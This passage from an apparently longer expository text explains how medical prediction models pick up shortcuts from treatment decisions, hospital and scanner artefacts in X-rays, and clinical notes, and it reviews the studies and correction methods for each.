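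The 2005 study by Cooper and colleagues included patients treated at home, but it still had to rely on a similar assumption. Its network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of those 394 had a dire outcome. The doctors had sent only 280 patients home, and five of them also had a dire outcome. It therefore looks as if the network could have sent many more patients home at no extra risk.

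However, doctors had admitted 132 of the 394 patients the network would have sent home. The reported counts imply that three of the five dire outcomes occurred among those 132 (2.3%) and two among the 262 the doctors had sent home (0.8%). These numbers are too small to prove anything, but they are what one would expect if doctors had admitted patients for reasons missing from the network's inputs. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how the 132 would have done at home.

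Their broader outcome reduces the treatment paradox somewhat. A patient who survives respiratory failure because of intensive care still counts as having had a dire outcome, so successful treatment does not make that patient look safe. In the test set, 27 of the 79 dire outcomes were intensive care admissions without death or another severe complication. But the outcome doesn't include patients whose early treatment kept them from getting that ill.

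### A model that people can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 hospital patients with a *generalized additive model*, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Theirs also included some pairs of features:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + contributions from selected pairs

Here *p* is the probability of death, *b* is a constant, and each *f* is a curve the model learns from the data. The curve for age, for example, shows how many points each age adds or subtracts. For a patient with a 10% risk, one extra point raises the risk to about 23%. The full model had 46 single-feature graphs and ten graphs for pairs of features, so a doctor could look at all of them.

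This model reached an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. It also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Its graphs showed the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, Caruana says the 1990s network probably also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule system produced no rules about them. This claim is a belief about the old network, not a test result, but if it is correct, the team was right to worry about errors it could not see.

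The graphs also showed problems with how the data were recorded. The heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no recorded values fell between 40 and 120, because the database stored normal values as zero. Patients with a zero for urea nitrogen, a blood measure of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to doctors not usually ordering the test for patients who seem healthy, but the database also stored normal results as zero, so these patients may have had healthy kidneys.

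An expert can correct the asthma error by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each graph's points average zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the predictions up or down overall.

### Jumps in risk at treatment thresholds

Readable curves can also show where clinicians change what they do. In the pneumonia model, risk rose slowly from age 50, then jumped slightly at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect changes in people's activity, insurance or willingness to seek care after retiring at around 65. The second may reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently, but it was less certain and could be an artefact of the model. In his later slides, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana warns that jumps at round numbers are "almost always due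 to human/social/policy effects".

A 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine* used interpretable models on MIMIC and found jumps in risk at round-number treatment thresholds. The risk of death rose with creatinine, which builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, but beyond a certain level it fell as creatinine continued to rise.

Treatment can produce such a curve even if higher creatinine is always more dangerous. In an invented example, the risk of death without treatment rises steadily from 20% at a creatinine of 4 milligrams per decilitre to 30% at 6, and doctors start dialysis at 5, which halves the risk. The recorded risk then climbs to 25% just below the threshold, drops to 12.5% just above it and reaches only 15% at 6. A model trained on these records would rate a patient with a creatinine of 6 as safer than one with a creatinine of 4.

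A sharp jump like this can be useful to researchers because patients just below and just above the threshold should be almost equally ill. A sudden difference in their death rates suggests that the treatment works and that some patients might benefit from earlier treatment. A gradual fall in risk is harder to interpret. For example, people on long-term dialysis can have high creatinine for years without being acutely ill, and they may have a lower risk than people whose kidneys have just failed.

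### Predicting risk under a specified treatment

The most direct remedy is to predict what would happen under a particular treatment, instead of under whatever care similar patients received. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this *counterfactual risk prediction*. With two options, the developer estimates one risk for a patient who gets the treatment and another for the same patient without it. For the choice between intensive care and an ordinary ward, this could work as follows:

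1. The developer sets the prediction time at the moment when doctors choose the level of care.
2. The inputs include the facts known at that time that influenced both the choice and the risk of death.
3. The model learns from these facts together with the level of care that each past patient received.
4. For a new patient, the user sets the level of care to "ward", and the model estimates the risk of death on the ward.

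Including the level of care does not leak information about the new patient, because the user chooses its value. In the invented table, this method gives a risk of 20% for asthma patients on the ward and 12% for the others. But these figures are correct only under three assumptions, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* says are often violated and sometimes impossible to test.

One is *consistency*, which means the treatment in the records is the treatment the doctor is considering. If "intensive care" meant a ventilator for some past patients and only closer monitoring for others, the model estimates the effect of a mixture of the two. Another is *no interference*, which means one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome. This assumption fails when giving one patient the last intensive care bed keeps another patient out.

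The hardest assumption to satisfy is usually *unconfoundedness*, which means that among patients with the same recorded facts, the choice of treatment doesn't depend on anything else that affects their risk. Suppose doctors sent asthma patients to intensive care when they looked exhausted, but nobody recorded the exhaustion. The 100 asthma patients on the ward would then be the healthier ones. If the other 900 would have had a 30% risk of death on the ward, the ward risk for all 1,000 would be 29%, not the 20% estimated from those 100.

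The table would be the same in both cases, with 45 deaths among the 900 and 20 among the 100. Ghassemi and colleagues point out that more data cannot settle such a question. Researchers can instead do a *sensitivity analysis*, which recalculates the risk for several assumed strengths of the hidden factor. If asthma patients need intensive care under all plausible assumptions, the uncertainty does not affect the decision.

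The method also needs past patients of each kind who received each treatment, which can be checked in the data. The 1990s hospital database had no patients treated at home, so using it to estimate their risk at home would require further assumptions.

A randomised trial can avoid some of these problems, but randomly sending pneumonia patients home would be unethical because some would be too ill. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues suggested randomising clinicians to work with or without the model's advice instead. Their 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which showing clinicians the output of a model that predicted death reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' wellbeing. The trial supports using that model, but not every model trained on similar records.

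*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) also predicted risk under specified preventive treatments, using the records of 4 million people in the United Kingdom. It models a treatment's effect through the risk factors that the treatment changes, as when a drug reduces risk by lowering blood pressure. The more flexible of its two models had an average calibration error of about 0.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 for the other.

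The approach assumes that researchers already know which factors affect which others. A low calibration error does not confirm this assumption, because each patient's records show what happened under only one course of treatment.

### When to correct a model by hand

Whether the asthma pattern is a problem depends on how people use the model, as with the chaplain's visit. Caruana's 2022 slides describe the pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients will do under usual care, and the model's low risk estimate for patients with asthma is correct for that purpose.

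Editing a model that will guide treatment by hand is defensible if there is good medical evidence for the direction of an effect and experts understand why the effect appears reversed in the data. The case is stronger if a mistaken edit would do little harm. Asthma meets these conditions fairly well, since setting its weight too high would mostly cause unnecessary admissions, although these also carry risks and use up beds.

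It is harder to know how large the correction should be. Deleting the asthma graph treats asthma as irrelevant. In the invented example, the predicted risk for asthma patients would then be about 11%, still only about half of their 20% risk on the ward. Redrawing the graph requires an estimate of asthma's true effect from a trial, other medical evidence or a causal analysis.

As with test orders, other features can make up for a deleted one. The pneumonia data, for example, included wheezing and a count of the patient's other diseases, which covered asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining graphs can change when developers add or remove a feature and retrain.

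Hand editing is most likely to give false reassurance when treatment has weakened an association without reversing it. Suppose only 30% of the asthma patients in the invented example had received intensive care, with the same death rates at each level of care. Their overall risk would be 15.5%, compared with 11.2% for the others. Asthma would appear to raise the risk, as a doctor would expect, so nobody would think to correct it. But the model would still underestimate the 20% risk for asthma patients on the ward. The same could happen with low blood pressure and confusion, which also prompt doctors to treat patients intensively.

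An ordinary test score can't show whether an edit to the model was right. The test patients with asthma received intensive care, so a model that correctly estimates how high their risk would be without that care will seem to predict too many deaths. The unedited model may well score higher even if it is more dangerous to use.

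## Marks of the hospital, the equipment and the patient group in medical images

A model trained only on X-rays can still learn shortcuts, even though the images contain none of the orders or billing codes found in hospital records. Somebody decided to take each X-ray, on a particular machine, with the patient standing or lying in bed, and these choices leave marks on the image. Like the watermarks in the earlier COVID-19 example, the marks become shortcuts when a disease is more common in images from one hospital, machine or patient group.

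### What an X-ray contains besides the disease

Some marks are easy to see, such as the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show which side of the body is which. Its style differs between hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional neural network, the standard type of network for images, to identify the hospital system that produced a chest X-ray. The network was correct for 99.95% of the test images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York.

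The network could identify the hospital without the token, although the token helped. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in how hospitals process and compress their images may explain this. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) cut X-rays from four datasets down to the central 8 by 8 pixels. A network still identified the right dataset 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

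Equipment can leave marks on images within a single hospital too. At Mount Sinai, another of Zech and colleagues' networks separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a model meant for one hospital could use the machine as a shortcut to predict pneumonia.

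Images also contain information about the patient. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained networks on fewer than 1,000 patients from one American hospital. The networks identified sex with an AUROC of 0.96, obesity with 0.91 and the presence of a pacemaker with 0.97. Age was harder to identify in this group (0.72), but in a larger public collection the AUROC for age was 0.95.

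### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In their main experiment, Zech and colleagues tested whether pneumonia models use such marks. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labeled positive for pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained one model on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images to test the models on a new hospital system.

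| Training data | AUROC on new patients from the same source | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH patients scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, even though it looks much better than the other models.

The reason is that most of the pairs behind the combined AUROC come from different hospitals. The combined test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. Applying the overall pneumonia rates gives about 2,869 and 265 positive images, and the pairs divide up as follows:

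| Image with pneumonia | Image without pneumonia | Share of all pairs | Ranking by hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.0% | right |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.5% | tie |
| NIH | NIH | 6.7% | tie |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | wrong |

A model that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, correctly orders 73.0% of the pairs of one positive and one negative image. Adding half of the tied pairs gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a model and got 0.861.

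The same table shows where the 0.931 came from. Given the scores of 0.805 and 0.733, pairs within one hospital can account for only about 0.20 of it. To reach 0.931, the model must have ranked about 98% of the pairs from different hospitals correctly, almost exactly the share it would get right by ranking them by hospital alone.

However, pooling the data did not clearly make the model worse. The pooled model scored higher in Indiana than either single-source model, but the difference may be due to chance because Indiana had only 39 positive images. The main harm was that a developer would have expected a score of 0.93 at a new hospital and gotten about 0.82.

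Zech and colleagues then varied the pneumonia rates on purpose. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5%.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUROC at the two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

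The more the rates differed, the better the models seemed in ordinary testing. In Indiana their performance dropped instead, but this drop is less certain because the confidence intervals are wide and overlap (0.55 to 0.73 in the first row, 0.65 to 0.82 in the balanced one).

Part of the original difference in rates came from labelling. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other sites. Most of the Mount Sinai images were also portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. A model that recognised the hospital was therefore picking up its labelling standard as well as differences in its patients.

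### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so the source predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined what models learn from such data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). In the 2020 preprint, they combined 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites with the NIH collection of 112,120 images from before the pandemic. Their networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

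To find out which parts of the image mattered, the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell to about one 280th for the positive one. As a check, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only four raised them as much for the negative image. In another negative image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These tests show that the networks used the markers and the patient's position, but because they were done on individual images, they don't show how much of the overall score came from them.

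DeGrave and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations for the drop. It occurred with simpler networks too, and with the original networks when the Spanish images counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

Collecting images from one region did not solve the problem either. The positive and negative X-rays in the Spanish dataset came from the Valencia region, but the negative ones came from a single hospital and a different period. Networks trained on this dataset also did well on X-rays from the same dataset but badly on X-rays from other sources.

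Some of the shortcuts carried over to the new data. The patient's position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, and networks could detect a patient's sex at new hospitals too. A model's score on outside data can therefore still depend partly on shortcuts. The researchers conclude that signs of the disease explain only a minority of the models' performance, though they found that networks can learn real signs, such as cloudiness in both lungs.

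The affected models probably did little direct harm. Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI* reports that DeGrave thought hospitals were unlikely to have used them, since doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. Better data curation may prevent some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated.

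### Chest drains in images of collapsed lungs

An image can also show that doctors have already made the diagnosis. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often let it out through a tube called a chest drain. Many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show a drain already in place, which is much easier to see than the thin edge of a collapsed lung.

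Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, measured the effect on a network trained with the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set accordingly. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. It was 0.87 overall, and 80% of the cases had a drain. (These figures don't quite fit together. If both groups were compared with the same healthy images, the overall AUROC would be about 0.91.)

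Like the chaplain's visit, a drain is a response to a condition that staff have already recognised. The patients without a drain are the ones who need the diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. In an emergency department, the network would do worst on the patients it was meant to find. Testing it at another hospital might not reveal this, since doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains.

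Drains can also make a model look biased against one sex. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known gap between men and women in how well models detect a collapsed lung. The share of patients with drains differed by sex, and when the researchers balanced it, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Much of the gap that seemed to come from anatomy therefore came from differences in treatment. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that performance fell on both the NIH collection and Stanford's CheXpert when the test left out images with drains.

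### How a second hospital can make a model worse

When a model performs poorly at a new hospital, developers often add that hospital's data to the training set. Compton and colleagues tested this approach with four public X-ray collections, from Boston (the MIMIC images), Stanford, the NIH and Spain. For each of nine labels, they trained one model on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second, then tested both models on patients from the two sources.

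The score was *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy in whichever group it does worst. With two hospitals, the four groups are patients with and without the disease at each hospital. Good results in a large group therefore can't make up for failure in a small one.

Adding the second hospital lowered this score in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the new data came from one of the test hospitals. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of images the same, the share rose to 51%, so some of the benefit of adding a hospital came from having more images.

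Pneumonia labels were positive for 6.8% of the Boston images and 1.3% of the NIH images, so a model trained on both can learn to suspect pneumonia when an image looks like a Boston one. This helps it with Boston patients who have pneumonia and NIH patients who don't, but makes it more likely to miss pneumonia at the NIH and to raise false alarms in Boston. A model trained only on Boston images has no such reason to learn the difference between the hospitals.

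The results mostly fit this explanation. In 37 of the 47 cases where the score fell, accuracy rose for the patients whom the hospital shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others. Adding a hospital also tended to hurt performance more when the disease was rarer there than at the original hospital. However, accuracy depends on the cut-off for calling an image positive, so a different cut-off might have recovered some of the loss.

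Extra data nearly always helped models detect an enlarged heart but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so models rely less on the hospital's marks. Median worst-group accuracy was low for both tasks, at 0.36 for an enlarged heart and 0.16 for pneumonia.

These findings don't contradict Zech and colleagues, whose combined model had the highest AUROC. A model can raise its pooled AUROC by telling the hospitals apart, even if this causes errors that lower its worst-group accuracy.

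### Methods for removing the shortcut

#### Balancing and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to make the disease equally common at every hospital in the training data. Suppose two hospitals supply 1,000 X-rays each, with pneumonia in 300 from the first and 100 from the second. Ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.66. A developer can balance the data by discarding 667 of the second hospital's 900 images without pneumonia, which raises its pneumonia rate to 30%. The hospital alone then no longer predicts pneumonia, but the developer loses a third of all the images.

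Reweighting keeps them all and makes some count for more in the loss. The weight of an image is the overall rate of its label divided by the rate of that label at its hospital:

| | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 | 0.80 / 0.70 = 1.14 |
| Second hospital | 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.00 | 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89 |

Each hospital now counts as if it had 200 patients with pneumonia and 800 without. The second hospital's 100 cases have a lot of influence, so any labelling errors among them do too.

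Compton and colleagues tested balancing the data by discarding images. Balancing improved the score in 45 of the 47 cases where adding data from another hospital had hurt performance, but the balanced model beat the one trained on a single hospital in only 33 of those. Balancing worsened the score in 26 of the 61 cases where adding a hospital had helped, probably because it reduced the amount of training data.

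Balancing the pneumonia rate across hospitals can also leave some of the shortcut in place. Suppose a faint haze on an X-ray can come from pneumonia or from the first hospital's scanner. Even when both hospitals have the same pneumonia rate, haze is weaker evidence of pneumonia in an image from the first hospital, so the model still predicts better if it can identify where the image came from. What it learned about haze may be wrong at a third hospital with a different scanner.

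#### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all patients, so a small group has little influence. A method called GroupDRO instead minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst. If a shortcut lowers the average loss but fails for elderly patients, their loss rises and GroupDRO gives them more weight. The developer has to know which group every training patient belongs to, and the method offers no direct protection to groups that nobody has defined.

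#### Penalising information about the source

Another approach, *adversarial training*, tries to remove the information from the model's internal features. A second network tries to guess the hospital, the machine or the patient's group from those features, while the main network learns to detect the disease and to make the guesses fail:

total loss for the main network = disease loss − λ × loss of the guessing network

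The number λ sets how much weight training gives to hiding the source, relative to the main network's own task. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) used this method to hide whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. Hospitals often use the front-to-back view for patients who can't stand, so the view can indicate how ill someone is. The resulting model detected pneumonia better at outside hospitals than an ordinary model did.

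Hiding the source of the images can't fix the early COVID-19 datasets. When every positive image comes from one source, hiding the source also hides the disease, as DeGrave and colleagues point out.

#### Learning the features from another disease

Jabbour and colleagues tried a method that does not require the developer to know what the shortcut is. They studied 1,296 patients with sudden respiratory failure and built training sets in which a patient characteristic matched the diagnosis perfectly. In one, all the patients with heart failure were older than those without it. In the test set, the characteristic and the diagnosis were unrelated.

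An ordinary network learned the shortcut. With sex as the shortcut, its AUROC for heart failure was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a network trained on data without the skew. Their alternative has two stages:

1. The network learns to detect pneumonia from data in which pneumonia is unrelated to the characteristic. (It starts from a network already trained on two large public collections.)
2. The developer freezes everything except the last layer, which has about 1,000 weights, and trains only that layer to detect heart failure from the skewed data.

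The last layer can only combine features that were useful for detecting pneumonia, such as fluid in the lungs, and the first stage did little to develop features for age. With age as the shortcut, the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

That is a large improvement, but the test had only 111 patients, and the confidence intervals (0.54 to 0.77 and 0.73 to 0.92) overlap slightly. The patients came from the same hospital as the training data, so the result does not show that the method works elsewhere. The method also requires a related disease with fairly clean data. Jabbour and colleagues also tested an artificial shortcut, the strength of a noise filter on the image. When the filter was also strongly linked to pneumonia in the first stage and was easy enough to detect, most of the benefit disappeared.

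### Whether the corrections last at new hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the most extensive test of these methods, which focused on demographic shortcuts. They trained 3,456 models on the MIMIC X-rays with six methods, including reweighting, GroupDRO and adversarial training, and tested the models on images from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

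The main measure was the *fairness gap*, the difference between two groups in how often the model misses disease. If a model misses 30% of enlarged hearts in young adults and 10% in people over 80, the gap is 20 percentage points. Ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 points between age groups. Models whose internal features held more information about a patient's group tended to have larger gaps. For age, the correlation was 0.82 in the task of recognising a healthy X-ray. This suggests the models were using the information, though a correlation can't prove it.

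The corrections worked at the original hospital. GroupDRO and adversarial training nearly closed a 20-point gap between age groups for enlarged hearts, and AUROC stayed about the same. But some fairer models were worse in other ways. When the task was to recognise a healthy X-ray, for instance, models with smaller gaps had larger differences between groups in how well the predicted probabilities matched the true rates.

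The improvement was unreliable at the new hospitals. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston usually had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over as well. Yang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of a task and a demographic characteristic. In five of them, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. But for fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98.

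One model, trained at Stanford to recognise healthy X-rays, wrongly called ill men and ill women healthy about equally often on Stanford images. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, a difference that a Boston hospital could not have predicted from the Stanford results.

Developers usually have no data from the hospitals that will buy their model, so Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a model using only the original data. Choosing the model whose features held the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps between groups at new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap in the original data. Among the training methods, adversarial training had the smallest average gap at new hospitals. This is the best evidence for penalising group information directly, but the result is an average over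 42 combinations of dataset, task and characteristic, and it concerns demographic groups, not hospitals or scanners.

Removing demographic information is sometimes a mistake. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, for example, so a model that ignored it would be less accurate. Yang and colleagues suggest matching the model's reliance on such a characteristic to its true causal effect, but developers often don't know what that effect is.

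### Newer imaging models

Zech, DeGrave, Compton, Jabbour, Yang, Oakden-Rayner and their colleagues all obtained their main X-ray results with DenseNet-121, a network design from 2017, so their exact numbers may not apply to current models. But the shortcuts are in the images, so a newer model trained on the same data could learn them too.

The 2025 review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that models still performed worse at new hospitals. They lost up to 24% of their specificity on outside data, although most caught more than 85% of cases. The review also found that training on several hospitals improved results elsewhere, which fits with Compton and colleagues' experiments, where extra data helped in many cases. This is a reason to check how each added hospital affects the model rather than avoid pooled data altogether.

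Recent research has paid more attention to unrecorded differences between images. Comparing results by age, sex or hospital can't reveal a problem caused by a scanner setting that the database doesn't include. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that small differences in how an image was taken can also worsen a model's performance without triggering the usual software checks for unfamiliar images.

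Researchers have also become more careful about blaming the model for a performance gap between groups. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, points out that such a gap can arise because the groups have different diseases. If the older patients in a test mostly have an enlarged heart and the younger ones mostly have pneumonia, a model that detects pneumonia poorly will seem biased against younger patients. The researchers therefore gave every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels before comparing the groups.

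## Language models that read clinical notes

The models described so far learned their associations from hospital records and images. A large language model, such as GPT-5 or Llama, first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, most of it unrelated to hospitals. When a clinician gives it a patient's notes and asks a question in plain English, the model may use associations from that training text, such as a link between heavy drinking and drug use, even if nobody has trained it on hospital data. If a developer trains it further on hospital notes, it can also learn the shortcuts in those notes.

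It is also harder to find out what a language model relies on. The Cambridge team found the priest's visit by ranking its network's inputs, and could have deleted that input and retrained the network. A language model has no such list of features. One nurse may write "chaplain visited", another "last rites given" and a third "family asked for Father Michael", so deleting the word "chaplain" would leave much of the same information in the notes.

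Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for a particular concept inside it. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports that three such models stored a patient's gender in a small part of the network. Changing the stored gender altered some of the models' predictions, including those about the patient's risk of depression. Race was more spread out and harder to change. Researchers must already suspect a concept to look for it this way, so the method can't replace a list that shows an unexpected feature.

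### Drug use inferred from drinking and smoking

*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models falsely report drug use when they read notes about a patient's social history. The notes came from MIMIC-III, and annotators had marked the information in them about alcohol, tobacco and drugs. The model had to find any mention of drugs and classify the patient's use as current, past, or "none or unknown". The main measure was the false-positive rate, the share of patients with no documented drug use whom the model labelled as current or past users.

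| Model and prompt | Patient drinks or used to | No known alcohol use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 66.2% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, warning against assumptions | 40.7% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% |
| Qwen 72B, three examples | 62.8% | 46.9% |
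| Med42 70B (adapted for medicine), three examples | 66.9% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 73.1% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on these notes | 32.4% | 12.2% |

Smoking had a similar effect. Without examples, Llama 3.1 70B wrongly reported drug use for 61.1% of smokers and former smokers, compared with 29.8% of the other patients. The model's task was to report the drug use documented in each patient's note, and a false entry can remain in a patient's record at every later appointment. The association could still help a researcher estimate drug use in a whole population, because people who drink or smoke may well be more likely to use drugs.

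To check whether the mentions themselves caused the errors, Sakib and colleagues deleted them and ran the models again. Without the mentions of alcohol, the 70B model's false-positive rate for drinkers fell from 66.2% to 55.2%. The rate for other patients also fell slightly, to 25.2%, so the gap between the two groups narrowed only from 37 to 30 percentage points. Something else in the drinkers' notes must account for most of the difference.

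The errors also differed by sex. Among drinkers, the 70B model without examples wrongly reported drug use for 74 of 104 men (71.2%) and 22 of 41 women (53.7%). These samples are small enough that the gap could conceivably be due to chance. Qwen 72B made this error more often for women (68.3%) than for men (60.6%), although Sakib and colleagues describe the pattern as persisting across models.

Changing the prompt helped considerably. Adding instructions to reason step by step to the three examples lowered the rate of false reports of drug use among drinkers from 48.3% to 33.8%, which was still five times the rate for other patients. The experiments measured only false positives. A prompt that makes a model less likely to report any drug use will also lower this rate, but it may cause the model to miss patients who do use drugs.

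### Irrelevant changes to patients' messages

A language model can also react to how a patient writes. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took 61 questions from cancer patients, based on summaries written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They changed each message in nine ways that should not affect the medical advice. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the language more uncertain or more dramatic, added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, and put the text entirely in lower case or in capitals.

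Four models answered the messages: GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med 20B. The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or other resource. Language models can answer the same message differently each time, so the researchers reran the original messages and subtracted the changes that appeared.

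On average, the changes altered the advice about managing at home in an additional 7.3% of cases. Dramatic language had the largest effect (12.9%), but even extra spaces had an effect (6.4%). In an additional 4.6% of cases, the advice changed from getting help to staying at home. Where clinicians' answers were available for comparison, wrong advice to stay at home rose by 4.1 percentage points. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so a test that reported only accuracy would have missed the problem.

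Women fared worse in several comparisons. For instance, after the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. When the researchers removed gender markers, gaps also appeared between patients a model inferred to be male and those it inferred to be female. Deleting a patient's sex from a message may therefore not stop a model from using it.

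In a second experiment, the models had to diagnose 1,333 cases, either from a written description or through a simulated conversation. Seven of the changes lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average. The average drop was 7.5 points with the written description and 7.6 in a conversation of several turns, which does not clearly support Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that conversation makes the problem worse.

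One weakness of the study is that Llama 3 8B rewrote the messages for four of the nine changes and also classified the answers. It could have altered the medical content or misread some answers. Altered content can't explain the results for typos, spaces and capital letters, because simple rules produced those changes. Human doctors may be less sensitive to such changes. *Typos, Slang Trip Up AI Medical Assessments* (2025) mentions follow-up research, still under review at the time, in which the same changes did not affect doctors' accuracy.

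All four models are now several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

### Medical image questions answered without the image

Gourabathina told MIT News that language models are "often trained and tested on medical exam questions" but then used for quite different tasks. Some of these exams include images, and a model can get many of the answers right without seeing the images.

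In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, with and without the images. Clinicians also picked out 175 NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer from the text alone. The table shows accuracy with the image and then without it.

| Model | NEJM | JAMA | 175 NEJM questions that need the image |
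|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% → 67.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% → 65.0% | 84.8% → 74.9% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9% → 67.0% | 84.8% → 82.7% | 61.7% → 37.7% |

Random guessing would score 20% on the 175 questions. Without the images, the older GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, as a doctor would want.

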